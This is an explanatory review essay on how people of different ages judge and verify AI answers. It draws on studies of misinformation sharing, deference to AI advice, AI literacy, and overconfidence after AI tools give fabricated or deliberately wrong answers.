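The best-known evidence of gullibility among older adults comes from Facebook. During the 2016 US presidential campaign, users over 65 shared nearly seven times as many articles from fake news sites as users aged 18 to 29, and about 2.3 times as many as those aged 45 to 65. *A systematic review on fake news research* explains that the researchers had controlled for ideology and education.

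Later papers often change the meaning of this finding. *A digital media literacy intervention for older adults* and *One Dose Is Not Enough* describe older people as seven times more likely to share fake news. But a few very active people can raise a group's average a lot even if most members share nothing. Some of the age difference may also come from what people see, since older users were about twice as likely to come across fake news on Twitter.

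Sharing an article is also different from believing it. *Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) pooled 31 American experiments in which 11,561 people aged 18 to 88 made more than 256,000 judgments about whether headlines were true. On average, people were right 68% of the time. Older participants were better than younger ones at telling true headlines from false, and were also more inclined to call any headline false. More years of education made no clear difference to how well people told the two apart.

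The researchers kept these two tendencies separate because they have different consequences. The more of the claims are true, the more true claims a cautious person will wrongly reject. Nearly all the headline experiments used equal numbers of true and false headlines, whereas a good AI tool may be right nine times in ten. The figures in the next table are invented.

| | Accepts true claims | Accepts false claims | Correct judgments when half the claims are true | Correct judgments when 90% are true |
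|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less cautious reader | 70% | 35% | 67.5% | 69.5% |
| More cautious reader | 62% | 20% | 71% | 63.8% |

The cautious reader is better at telling true from false, since she accepts true claims 42 percentage points more often than false ones, compared with 35 for the other reader. She does better on the headlines but worse on the AI answers, because most of the AI answers she rejects are true. If she looks up the answers she doubts instead of rejecting them, she loses only time. So an older person's suspicion of headlines would be useful with a chatbot mainly if it led her to check.

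Other studies find less of an advantage for older people. In *Fake News Detection in Aging During the Era of Infodemic*, Pehlivanoglu, Lin and colleagues (2021) used whole articles instead of headlines and found that adults aged 61 to 87 detected fake articles about as well as adults aged 18 to 35. *One Dose Is Not Enough* describes research in five countries that found only a weak link between age and susceptibility to COVID-19 misinformation in every country except Mexico.

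Sultan and colleagues don't know why the age group that judges headlines best also shares the most false news. The two findings may partly describe different people. The sharing data came from Facebook users, while the older people in the headline experiments took part in online research and may be better with computers than most people their age. People may also share an article without thinking about whether it is true, for instance because it annoyed them or a friend would enjoy it.

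There is another reason to doubt that skill with headlines will transfer to AI answers. People in the pooled experiments judged headlines better when they could see which outlet published them. If older people do well partly because they have had decades to learn which outlets are reliable, they lose some of that advantage with an AI answer, which combines many sources into one text.

### Who follows the AI's advice

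Three experiments measured how people of different ages respond when an AI disagrees with them or argues for a wrong answer. In *Algorithm, expert, or both?* (Kornowicz and Thommes, 2025), 216 people in Britain judged whether patients had heart disease and whether football teams had won, using a list of facts about each patient or match. They then saw a prediction program's answer whenever it differed from theirs. They switched to the program's answer 45% of the time, and the chance of switching fell by 0.36 percentage points for each year of age. If that trend is steady, a 60-year-old would switch about 11 percentage points less often than a 30-year-old.

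This is weak evidence about older adults, because the average participant was 34. The researchers also looked at 12 personal characteristics without predicting an effect of age. Even if none of the 12 had a real effect, there would be about a one-in-five chance of at least one result this strong. Switching less also didn't make people more accurate. When the program disagreed with someone, it was right 62% of the time, so people who ignored it were usually wrong.

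Gullibility is easier to measure when some of the AI's answers are wrong. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, showed 205 people a series of AI answers with explanations, many of which argued persuasively for a wrong answer. Participants aged 18 to 24 trusted the misleading explanations only 0.14 points less than the sound ones on a seven-point scale. Among people aged 65 and over, the difference was 1.07 points, the largest of any age group. Older participants also relied more on what they already knew and less on the explanation. The oldest group was small, so its figure is uncertain, but the groups aged 45 to 64 also lowered their trust in misleading explanations much more than the youngest group did.

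A Japanese experiment found that older people changed their decisions more readily than students after a counterargument from ChatGPT. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, tested 56 students and 74 people aged 65 to 83. The two groups reported about the same trust in AI, although 84% of the students and only 12% of the older adults had ever used a chatbot. Participants considered two moral dilemmas in which a runaway trolley would kill five people. In the switch dilemma, they could save the five by diverting the trolley onto a track where it would kill one person. In the footbridge dilemma, they would have to push a man off a bridge into its path. After deciding, each participant watched a recording of ChatGPT writing an argument for the opposite view, read it aloud and decided again.

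| | Students who reversed their judgment | Adults 65 and over who reversed their judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Switch dilemma | 23% | 39% |
| Footbridge dilemma | 32% | 41% |

The overall age difference in reversals could be due to chance (p = .08), but older adults also shifted further along the rating scale in the switch dilemma, and that difference was statistically significant. They did so even though they had been more confident in their first judgments. Neither stated trust nor earlier use of chatbots predicted who would reverse.

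This shouldn't be called gullibility, because the dilemmas have no agreed answer and it can be reasonable to change one's mind after hearing a good argument. The experiment also had no group that heard the same argument from a person, or that answered twice without hearing an argument. The experimenter reminded participants of their first answer before playing the argument against it, and some may have taken that as a hint to change it. Tamura and colleagues also point out that nearly all the older adults were new to chatbots, so the effects of age and inexperience are hard to separate.

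But the Japanese sample has one clear advantage. The team had originally drawn its older participants at random from the official register of residents, and it tested them in person. The other two experiments recruited online, as did many of the headline studies. Online recruitment may therefore make older people look more discerning than they are. This is a guess, since the Japanese participants had also volunteered for earlier research, and a moral dilemma is a very different task from spotting a factual error.

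### Knowledge, memory and habit

Some of these conflicting results make sense if older people have more knowledge but less working memory. When Tamura and colleagues gave their participants ten standard cognitive tests, the students did better on every one except vocabulary. This is the usual pattern, because knowledge of words and facts holds up well in old age while speed and working memory decline. A reader can often reject a false headline from what she already knows. Resisting an unfamiliar argument that approaches a question from five angles, as ChatGPT's did, requires her to keep its parts in mind while she looks for a weakness.

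The evidence for the memory part of this explanation is mixed. In the footbridge dilemma, older adults who reversed their judgment scored lower on nearly all the tests than those who kept theirs, but the groups did not differ this way in the switch dilemma. If working memory were the main reason, it should have mattered in both.

People who check answers against what they already know can go wrong because knowledge goes out of date. In the 1970s, doctors commonly advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts. They now recommend the back, because babies who sleep that way are less likely to die suddenly. A grandmother may reject a chatbot's correct advice because it contradicts what she learned as a young mother. She would need to look it up to find out that the advice has changed, but she may see no reason to if she feels she knows the subject.

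Memory may also matter after people have read an answer. Psychologists have found that older adults are more prone to the misinformation effect, in which false details heard after an event enter a person's memory of it. *Do cognitive abilities reduce eyewitness susceptibility to the misinformation effect?* (2024) links this to the decline of certain mental abilities, and mentions the ability to remember where a detail came from as a possible protection. A man who reads a doubtful claim about his pension and plans to check it tomorrow may remember the claim next week but forget that it came from a chatbot, so he would do better to check it at once.

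Cohn and colleagues also suggest a cohort explanation. Baby Boomers grew up with newspapers and television news, which come from institutions with names and reputations. A chatbot is not clearly an institution, so they may be reluctant to believe it. The older people in *How older adults manage misinformation and information overload* (2024) did prefer traditional media, and they described deliberate strategies for protecting themselves from false information. They also said they could spot it easily and that other people were more at risk. People of all ages tend to think this about themselves, so the claim is poor evidence of skill.

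Habits formed with newspapers could explain why Baby Boomers gave lower ratings for accuracy, but they explain the pattern of checking poorly. People who trust only established institutions should want to check a chatbot's travel advice and recipes as well as its answers about medicines, yet older people were less inclined to check answers about travel and cooking. Differences in stakes and knowledge fit the pattern across all five subjects better. Newspaper habits could even discourage checking, because people who read a good newspaper leave most of the checking to its editors.

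The explanations also lead to different forecasts. If older adults check answers about medicines because of their health, the next generation should do so too, since people who turn 70 in 2050 will still have prescriptions to worry about. If they check because they grew up trusting newspapers and broadcasters, the habit will probably fade as people who grew up with social media replace them. *Empowerment or disempowerment?* (Chen, Qian and Zhao, 2026) describes a "new generation of older adults" in China who have more education and digital experience than earlier generations. According to the paper, they use AI readily for health advice but can't always tell when it is wrong, and they encounter more of its errors because they use it more.

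## How familiarity with technology changes checking

Familiarity with technology can mean using AI tools often, being good with phones and computers, or understanding how AI works, which researchers call AI literacy. People often use such familiarity to explain why older and younger adults check AI answers differently. Knowing the subject of the question is separate from all three, but it can matter more. A retired pharmacist who has tried ChatGPT twice will miss different errors than a student who uses it all day.

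### What each kind of familiarity should do

A check is worth making if it removes enough risk to justify the effort. Frequency of use, skill with devices, AI literacy and knowledge of the subject affect this balance in different ways.

People who use a tool frequently get a sense of how often it is wrong. They should check less if it has been reliable and more if it hasn't. The accuracy of that sense depends on how well they notice errors.

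Skill with devices makes checking faster, which should lead skilled people to check more. Someone who can open a second tab, find the pension authority's page and return to the chatbot may need a minute, while someone who loses the chatbot's answer whenever they leave the page may need ten and will probably stop trying after a few attempts.

AI literacy should mostly change which answers people check. Someone who knows that language models are weak on rarely mentioned facts will look up the opening hours of a small-town tax office but not the boiling point of water. She will also know that asking the chatbot "are you sure?" is not an independent check.

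People who know a subject have less need to look things up. A pharmacist can compare an answer about warfarin with what she remembers, so she will probably look up fewer answers than a layperson and still catch more errors.

Some of these effects increase checking and others reduce it, so a survey with a single question about "familiarity" could find no link with checking even if each kind of familiarity had a strong effect. *Are older adults using ChatGPT for medical advice?*, a survey of Americans aged 50 and over, at least separates two kinds by asking how familiar people are with ChatGPT and how often they use it. Most other research has few older participants or none.

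### Health answers from chatbots and search engines

*Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 297 people on a website that pays its members to take part in research. Their average age was 36, and 29 were 55 or over. About a fifth had used a chatbot for health information in the past year.

| Source of health information | Cross-checked it | Followed it |
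|---|---|---|
| Search engines | 49.5% | 63.2% |
| Health websites | 31.0% | 65.0% |
| Health forums | 22.6% | 58.3% |
| Chatbots | 19.4% | 48.4% |
| Voice assistants | 12.5% | 41.7% |

The paper reports 63 chatbot users, but its percentages match a total of 62. Twelve people (19.4%) cross-checked and 30 (48.4%) followed the advice, whereas a total of 63 would give 19.0% and 47.6%. Participants could skip questions, so one chatbot user probably skipped these.

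Thirty people followed a chatbot's advice and only 12 cross-checked any, so at least 18 followed it without checking. At least 20 neither followed advice nor cross-checked any. Some of them may not have checked because they never meant to act on the answer.

Yun and Bickmore see the low figures for chatbots as a sign of caution. Caution plausibly explains the low share of users who followed the advice, but it less easily explains the low share who checked it. Both figures may be low because the questions covered a whole year, and people who use a search engine every week have more chances to check or follow something than people who tried a chatbot twice. Chatbot users were also less likely to ask about serious matters. 54% of them asked about a condition or symptoms and 27% about medicines, compared with 85% and 51% of search engine users.

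People also checked information from search engines and chatbots differently. Asking a health professional was the most common way to check search engine results, mentioned in 40 of 132 descriptions. At that rate, about five of the 16 descriptions for chatbots would have mentioned a professional, but none did. People checked chatbot answers mainly with Google and medical websites.

Familiarity with ChatGPT had almost no correlation with cross-checking (0.01). People who felt able to find and use health information online checked slightly more (0.12), as one would expect if skill makes checking easier. People who liked AI checked slightly less (−0.13), although the paper's discussion section describes this link as positive. These correlations are all tiny, but they are based on how often people checked information from all their online sources combined, so the effects on checking chatbots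 alone could be stronger.

### How many people check, and with how many sources

Rates of checking were much higher in other surveys. Oyemike and colleagues surveyed AI users in Kenya and Nigeria, and 84.6% said they compared AI answers with an outside source. Ryser and colleagues found that 38% of their mostly German and Swiss participants always checked ChatGPT's output, 51% sometimes did and 11% never did. But Ryser and colleagues also cite a global survey in which 66% of employees said they relied on AI output without checking it.

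The wording of the questions probably explains much of this range. Oyemike and colleagues counted anyone who named at least one outside source, so someone who looked up one answer last month counts the same as someone who looks up everything. People may also give a more generous account of their general habits than of what they did with particular answers. Ryser and colleagues noticed that some participants who claimed to check everything also admitted accepting the chatbot's summaries uncritically.

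People usually consult one source when they check an AI answer. The median number of sources was one in Kenya and Nigeria, except among the six people who reported all four kinds of problem that the researchers asked about. For a question about pensions, one source is enough if it is the pension authority's own page. But 64.5% of participants named Google, while 24.1% named academic or official databases, and a Google search may now begin with another AI answer.

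Nearly four in five of these participants used AI every day, so people can use AI heavily and still check its answers at least occasionally. The participants were also young, with 95% under 35. Those with slow or weak internet connections checked a little less than the others (80.7% against 87.2%). The difference could be due to chance, but it is consistent with the effort of checking discouraging people from doing it.

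### How students check in practice

Chat histories don't depend on people remembering their own habits correctly. In *From Retrieval to Synthesis*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 36 American undergraduates over one academic year, a total of 10,536 messages. The students checked code by running it, but they judged explanations of concepts by whether they "sounded right" against what they already knew.

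Running code is a very good check because it takes almost no effort and usually shows at once if something is wrong. An explanation of a concept produces no error message, and whether it sounds right depends on how much the student already knows. One student knew enough chemical engineering to notice that ChatGPT had left the density out of a calculation. Another asked for recent young adult novels and got a made-up title with a detailed plot and a publication date. When the student asked where to find the book, ChatGPT suggested bookshops and libraries. The student asked one unrelated question and then left. Ammari and colleagues interpret such exits as a quiet loss of trust, but this student may just as well have left to look for the book.

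Only seven of the 36 students openly questioned or tested ChatGPT's reliability, and the words "are you sure" appeared in six messages. These figures understate how much the students checked, because a chat history doesn't show when a student opens a textbook.

The histories also show a difference between frequent use and AI literacy. In a year of conversations, no student asked which version of ChatGPT they were using, whether it could search the web or whether it remembered earlier chats, though they may have learned this elsewhere. Ammari and colleagues argue that students gain a practical skill, "repair literacy", by working out why an answer failed and getting a better one. That seems right for the failures students notice, but practice at repairing bad code won't help anyone recognise that a novel ChatGPT mentions doesn't exist.

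### Does knowing more about AI help?

People who know less about AI are often keener to use it. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found this in several populations. In one study, 234 students took a 25-question test about AI, then rated how far they would let a chatbot write four assignments for them, from 1 (not using it) to 5 (handing in its text unchanged). Students who got ten more answers right gave ratings about half a point lower on average. In another study, 401 online workers took a different test, and those who scored lower reported using AI tools more often over the previous six months.

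People who know less about AI tend to be more open to using it. But when the researchers asked 36 executives at a European insurance company whom they would target with new AI products, all 36 chose customers who knew more about AI. The researchers think people who know less are more open to AI because it seems more magical to them. Yet these people also rated AI's abilities lower than better-informed people did, and feared its effects more.

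In the journal's press release, *Viewing AI as Magical Sparks Adoption Among Less Tech-Savvy Consumers*, Stone presents this as a finding about people who are not "tech-savvy". That confuses AI literacy with general ease with technology. In the study of online workers, the link hardly changed when the researchers accounted for people's readiness to adopt new technology. The results therefore don't necessarily describe a grandfather who struggles with his phone.

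The link reversed for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities such as humour or feeling. Explaining a pension rule is probably closer to those tasks than writing a love poem is, so people who know more about AI may be keener to use it for factual questions. The finding also has limited implications for checking because Tully and colleagues measured only willingness to use AI, and a person can be eager to use a chatbot and still be careful with its answers.

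Knowing about AI does not seem to protect people from overconfidence either. For *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had 246 Americans, aged 40 on average, solve 20 logic problems from a law school entrance test and required them to consult ChatGPT on each one. Participants got 13.0 right on average but thought they had got 16.5, more than the top scorer's 16. They also believed that ChatGPT alone would have scored 17.7, but it averaged 13.7. Much of their confidence in themselves may therefore have come from trusting ChatGPT too much.

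Participants who rated their AI literacy higher were more confident and judged their own scores less accurately. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes a later version of the research, with about 500 people, in which most users rarely sent ChatGPT more than one message per question. Researcher Robin Welsch says there that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence".

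It is too strong to say that AI literacy brings overconfidence, because the researchers measured literacy with a questionnaire that asked people to rate their own understanding. People who tend to overrate themselves will give themselves high marks for both AI literacy and logic, even if neither affects the other. A link with overconfidence is also partly built in if the definition of AI literacy includes confidence. For example, *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), a paper on Canadians' skills and AI policy, treats belief in one's own ability as part of AI literacy.

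The two sets of results are compatible because Tully and colleagues tested people's knowledge of AI, while Fernandes and colleagues asked people to rate their own. Someone who has read a lot about AI online may do badly on the test but rate their knowledge highly. They would then be both keen to use a chatbot and too sure of the result.

Using AI does not always make people overconfident. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment with 704 people, participants predicted their scores on a six-problem final test. Those who had worked with an AI assistant guessed about half a point too low on average, and those who had worked without one guessed about one point too low. The difference between the groups could be due to chance.

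### Caution or complacency

People disagree about whether using AI tools makes users more cautious or more complacent. Users may learn caution from the errors they run into, or they may start accepting everything because the tool is usually right. Some evidence supports each view.

For *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), Hümmer, Durner and colleagues surveyed students and staff at a German institute of technology three times over six months. Daily AI use rose from 52% to 96%, while the other changes were less steady.

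| | First survey (21 people) | Second (36) | Third (23) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI for difficult problems | 52.4% | 52.8% | 73.9% |
| Confident they can check the solutions | 85.7% | 91.4% | 68.1% |
| Confident they can solve such problems alone | 90.0% | 85.7% | 72.7% |
| Rating of AI's reliability, from 1 to 8 | 4.1 | 5.0 | 4.9 |

The researchers call this a verification bottleneck, in which people give AI their difficult problems while losing confidence that they can check the results. But the figures for checking fell only from about 18 of 21 people in the first survey to about 15 of 22 in the last, which could easily be chance. Some people dropped out between surveys and others joined, and the share of students rose from 43% to 61%, so the last group may have been less confident from the start. The surveys also included nobody aged 70 or over.

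Even if the fall is real, it could be a sign of caution. Hümmer and colleagues asked people whether they could check, not whether they did, and some people may have become less confident because they learned that checking is hard. By the last survey, about half described combining a web search with ChatGPT, up from 14%. However, only 48% solved the hardest test problem in that survey, while 94% of those who rated their answer to it thought it was right. This gap is large, although the people who gave a rating may not be typical of the whole group.

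*A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) gives a plausible account of how complacency develops. People normally take difficulty as a signal to slow down and check their work. Quick, fluent answers remove that difficulty, so people accept them, especially when the subject is new to them. But because the review was designed to collect negative effects, we can't use it to judge how common those effects are compared with cases in which people became more careful.

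Some respondents to Ryser and colleagues' survey had become more careful. One had once believed "almost naively" that ChatGPT would probably answer everything correctly, and another had begun to question things much more. Two others had used chatbots for months but apparently learned only from an example in the survey that chatbots invent things. One of them wrote, "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure".

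Frequent users may also look complacent in a survey because wary people become occasional users or stop altogether, leaving the more trusting people in the group. One of Ryser and colleagues' participants, for example, went back to ordinary googling after hearing about false answers. Checking less can also be reasonable, as when someone stops checking a tool's recipes after its error rate falls from 10% to 1%.

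The best way to reconcile the two claims is to suppose that people learn caution from using AI mainly where its errors are obvious. A programmer whose code crashes learns to test it. Someone who asks about history, nutrition or pension law notices few errors even if there are many, and so learns little caution. This fits the students' habits and the finding from Kenya and Nigeria that people who complain of wrong or unsourced answers check more. To test it properly, researchers would have to follow the same people for about a year and record what they look up, both on subjects where errors are obvious and on subjects where they aren't.

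### The expert who seldom uses chatbots and the novice who always does

In an invented example, a long-retired pharmacist of 74 who is new to chatbots and a man of 30 who uses them daily but knows nothing about medicines each ask the same 100 questions about medicines. Ten of the answers are wrong. She doubts seven of the wrong answers and ten of the right ones, the latter because official advice has changed since she retired. He doubts one wrong answer and two right ones. Looking up an answer always settles whether it is right.

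| | Answers looked up | Errors caught | Errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist looks up what she doubts | 17 | 7 | 3 |
| Daily user looks up what he doubts | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Daily user looks up 30 answers at random | 30 | 3 | 7 |
| Daily user looks up 70 answers at random | 70 | 7 | 3 |

If the daily user looks up 30 answers at random, he would check nearly twice as often as the pharmacist, who looks up 17, yet accept more than twice as many errors. He would have to look up 70 to do as well as she does. Survey counts of how often people check are therefore a poor guide to how well protected they are, particularly when comparing older people who have long experience of a subject with younger people who have long experience of chatbots.

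The pharmacist may be worse at catching errors than the example suggests. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, people who thought they knew a subject well were not clearly better at judging AI answers about it, though probably few of them had 40 years of practice. The errors she misses will also tend to be dangerous ones that agree with what she learned long ago. If the chatbot cites an invented journal article, she may believe it, because references with a volume and page number were nearly always real during her career. The daily user is more likely to have seen a false reference, and he can open a link in seconds.

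Her weakness is much easier to make up for than his. She can learn in an afternoon that chatbots invent references, and she can make a habit of looking up anything that may have changed since she retired. He would need much longer to learn pharmacology, and checking only the answers that seem wrong won't help him, because wrong answers about medicines seldom seem wrong to him. He should look up every answer about a dose or a combination of drugs before he acts on it, however many times the chatbot has been right about other things.

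## What confident wrong answers do to people's beliefs

Someone who gets a false answer from an AI tool may give it as their own answer, feel sure of it, and still believe it weeks later. Any of these can happen without the others. A man who copies a chatbot's answer into a quiz may have little faith in it, and someone who is sure of an answer today may have forgotten it by next week. Researchers have plenty of evidence on what people answer, some on how sure they feel, and very little on what they still believe later.

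### The loss of "I don't know"

Most experiments on AI advice only mark people's answers right or wrong. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, also counted how often people suspended judgment. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* and the vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. The researchers chose details that few people write about online so that their language model, Step 3.5 Flash, would make up its answers, and it nearly always did. They randomly assigned which participants had access to the model.

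In Study 1a, people could send each question to the model. It failed to reply to about a tenth of the requests, so Study 1b repeated the experiment with prerecorded replies. The later studies used the same replies and paid half of the participants for accuracy. In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically beside every question.

| Study | Paid for accuracy | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
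|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a (314 people) | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b (310) | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 (812) | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 (843) | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 (853) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The biggest fall in "I don't know" answers, from 44% to 3%, comes from Study 1b, which has no figures for accuracy or confidence. The usual figure for accuracy, a fall from 27.5% to 9.2% of answers correct, comes from the pooled unpaid groups in Studies 2, 3 and 4. The two falls therefore describe different groups of people.

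People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right. Among the unpaid participants in Study 3, the AI group gave 30 fewer "I don't know" responses per 100 and 17 fewer right answers, so they gave 47 more wrong ones. Because right answers also fell, some people must have accepted the AI's wrong answer in place of a right one they already had or would have reached.

The fall in right answers is partly due to lenient marking. The researchers accepted "a car" for Monica's vehicle, so someone without AI who typed "a car" was marked right, while someone who copied the AI's "Fiat 500" was marked wrong, although neither knew that she drives a Toyota Aygo. Two of the 18 recorded AI answers matched accepted ones, so a person who copied every AI answer would have got about 11% right, very close to the unpaid AI groups' scores in Studies 2 and 3.

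Laziness may explain part of the fall in "I don't know" answers. The basic payment was 30 pence, and the researchers counted blanks and random typing as "I don't know". A participant in a hurry might leave the box blank if she has no AI and copy the AI's answer if she has one, without any change in what she thinks she knows.

### How sure people felt

Study 2 makes laziness an unlikely explanation for the whole effect, because it asked people after each question how confident they were, from 0 to 100. Among unpaid participants, average confidence was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it. Subtracting the percentage of right answers gives the amount of overconfidence:

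$$\text{without AI: } 29.6 - 27.6 = 2.0 \qquad\qquad \text{with AI: } 75.9 - 10.0 = 65.9$$

People without AI had a good idea, on average, of how little they knew, while people with AI were wrong nine times in ten but thought they were right three times in four.

However, the 66-point gap arose because the researchers chose questions the model usually got wrong. Expecting an AI tool to be right three times in four is modest, given that Google's AI Overviews scored 91% in Oumi's test. If the researchers had chosen questions on which the model was right 76% of the time, the same confidence would have produced no overconfidence. The result is better evidence that people couldn't recognise a made-up answer than that they trust AI too much in general.

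People had little information for judging the answers they received. Asenath, a character in *Joseph: King of Dreams*, has a pet cat, but the three recorded answers gave her a female capuchin monkey, a falcon and a dove. The software picked one of these answers at random for each person who asked, so people couldn't notice that the answers contradicted each other.

Better models make fewer such mistakes. Marcoccia and colleagues put the questions to three leading chatbots in July 2026, and the chatbots were often right, but all three were wrong about Monica's vehicle. ChatGPT's answer was a scooter, Gemini's was the bus, and Claude's was the wrong model of Toyota.

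### Payment for accuracy

In the paid groups, people gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and lost nothing for saying "I don't know". Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that payment would make people suspend judgment more often, but that AI would weaken this effect. The data did not support this prediction. In Study 3, payment raised "I don't know" answers by nine points without AI and by six points with it, but that difference could easily be chance. In Study 2, payment had no clear effect on "I don't know" answers, with or without AI. Studies 3 and 4 reminded people of the payment before every question, which may be why payment had more effect in those studies.

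Payment consistently improved accuracy when AI was present, by between five and seven points in each of the three studies. Without AI, it helped only in Study 2. (Marcoccia and colleagues reverse this finding in one sentence about Study 4, evidently by mistake, since all their figures show the gain where AI was present.)

Paid participants seem to have done better because they relied on the AI less. In Study 2 they asked for its advice on an average of 4.9 of the six questions, compared with 5.4 among unpaid participants, and in Study 3 on 4.5 compared with 5.3. In Study 4 everyone saw the advice, so paid participants must have ignored it more often. The researchers did not record whether people looked answers up elsewhere, so some of the improvement may have come from web searches.

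Even paid participants with AI would have done much better to leave every answer blank. In Study 3, they got 16% of the questions right and 76% wrong, which works out to a loss of about 36 cents over six questions, compared with about three cents for those without AI. In Study 2, paid participants with AI were still overconfident by 56 points.

### Answers nobody asked for

Of the five studies, Study 4 is the closest to a search engine putting an AI summary above its links. It is also the most relevant to older adults, since more Americans over 65 read such summaries than use chatbots. Among unpaid participants, "I don't know" answers fell from 35% to 1%.

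This is about the same fall as in Study 3, where people had to ask for the advice. Participants in Study 3 asked on nearly every question, so almost everyone saw the AI's answers in both studies. Having to ask could still make a difference in daily life, where a person who would never ask a chatbot about her pension may see an AI answer about it when she searches for the pension office's phone number.

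### Reasoning problems and "cognitive surrender"

The film questions can't show what happens when the AI is sometimes right. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) secretly varied the AI's accuracy in three experiments with 1,372 people and 9,593 attempts at reasoning problems. Each problem had a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but most people first think it costs ten.

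People given access to AI could open a chat with ChatGPT beside each problem. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation either way. In the first experiment, 359 people took part in a university laboratory, and those with AI access opened the chat on just over half of the problems. When they did, they gave the AI's answer 93% of the time if it was right and 80% if it was wrong.

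The 80% figure is too high as a measure of the AI's influence, because many people would have given the tempting answer even without the AI. The share of problems that people solved is a fairer measure.

| | Solved without AI | Solved when the AI was right | Solved when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 46% | 71% | 32% |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 42% | 69% | 31% |
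| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 64% | 81% | 46% |

The columns for AI include problems on which people never opened the chat, so the effect on those who did was larger.

Shaw and Nave call this pattern cognitive surrender, which they define as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person uses a tool, such as a calculator, for part of a task and keeps thinking about the rest. When people in the three experiments consulted an AI that was wrong, they gave its answer 73% of the time, and Shaw and Nave count all of these cases as surrender. People rejected the AI's answer and solved the problem in 20% of cases, and rejected it but still got the problem wrong in the other 7%.

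But we can't tell from someone's answer how hard they thought about it. Suppose a woman works through the bat-and-ball problem, wrongly gets ten cents, and then finds that the chatbot agrees. She would be counted among the 73% even though she made the mistake on her own. The experiments show that wrong advice makes people less accurate, but not how often people stop thinking.

AI also raised confidence here, though by much less than in the film study. In the first experiment, average confidence was 77% among people with AI and 65% among people without it. About half of the AI's answers were wrong, so people with AI solved roughly 51% of the problems. They were about 26 points overconfident, compared with 20 for people without AI. People who happened to get more wrong answers from the AI were not clearly less confident than the rest.

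### Hurry, money and feedback

In the second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave half of 485 people only 30 seconds for each problem. The time limit cut the share of problems people solved without AI from 47% to 33%. Among people who used the chat at least twice, it cut accuracy from 80% to 71% when the AI was right, and from 20% to 12% when it was wrong. Even with the time limit, then, these users did far better when the AI was right than people without AI did with no time limit. But people chose how much to use the chat, so the frequent users may have differed from the others in other ways. The time limit made no clear difference to how often people followed wrong advice.

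In the third experiment, half of the 450 participants could earn 20 cents for each right answer, plus entry into a lottery, and were told after each problem whether they had solved it. They rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the other half. They also followed right advice slightly more often, so they had become better at telling right advice from wrong, not just more suspicious of all advice.

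But payment and feedback improved people's reasoning at least as much when they worked without AI. As the table shows, people without these incentives solved 42% of the problems alone and 31% when the AI was wrong, a drop of about 12 points. People with payment and feedback solved 64% and 46%, a drop of nearly 19 points. The larger drop could be due to chance, because each person solved only one problem without AI. Still, there is no sign that the incentives reduced the harm done by wrong answers, even though people rejected more of them.

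Shaw and Nave combined payment with feedback, so their experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Jones and colleagues varied feedback by itself. Their participants discussed five questions with an AI assistant that always argued for the right answer with some people and always for the wrong answer with others. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they went along with the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without feedback, they went along with the reliable assistant 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%, so people did not work out from the conversations alone that an assistant was always wrong.

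### Is it sensible to defer?

One objection to these experiments is that people who follow a usually reliable tool are behaving sensibly, and that researchers have made them look foolish by rigging the tool. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be the best policy, and their own figures support this. If the AI is right on a share *p* of the problems, people in their first experiment should solve

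$$71.0\,p + 31.5\,(1-p)$$

per cent of them. This is more than the 45.8% they solve alone whenever *p* is above 0.36. An AI that was wrong on most of the problems could therefore still have improved their scores. With one that was right nine times in ten, they would solve 67%. The threshold is so low because the AI's mistakes were often the ones people would have made themselves. It would be higher for subjects a person knows well, and the calculation assumes that people treat a better tool the same way.

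The objection is less convincing as a full explanation of the film studies. Under their payment rule, participants gained on average by giving any answer that was more likely to be right than wrong. Paid participants with AI in Study 2 were 74% confident on average, so by their own estimate they had good reason to use its advice. Yet they asked for it less often than unpaid participants, who saw advice of the same quality. This suggests that some people had doubts about the AI that they ignored when no money depended on the answer.

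Jones and colleagues also found that people relied on the assistant heavily from the start and cut back only when they saw it was wrong. Starting with high trust is reasonable if most AI answers are right, but it becomes a problem on subjects where people don't notice mistakes. Similarly, in Yazan and colleagues' trivia experiment, people who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong.

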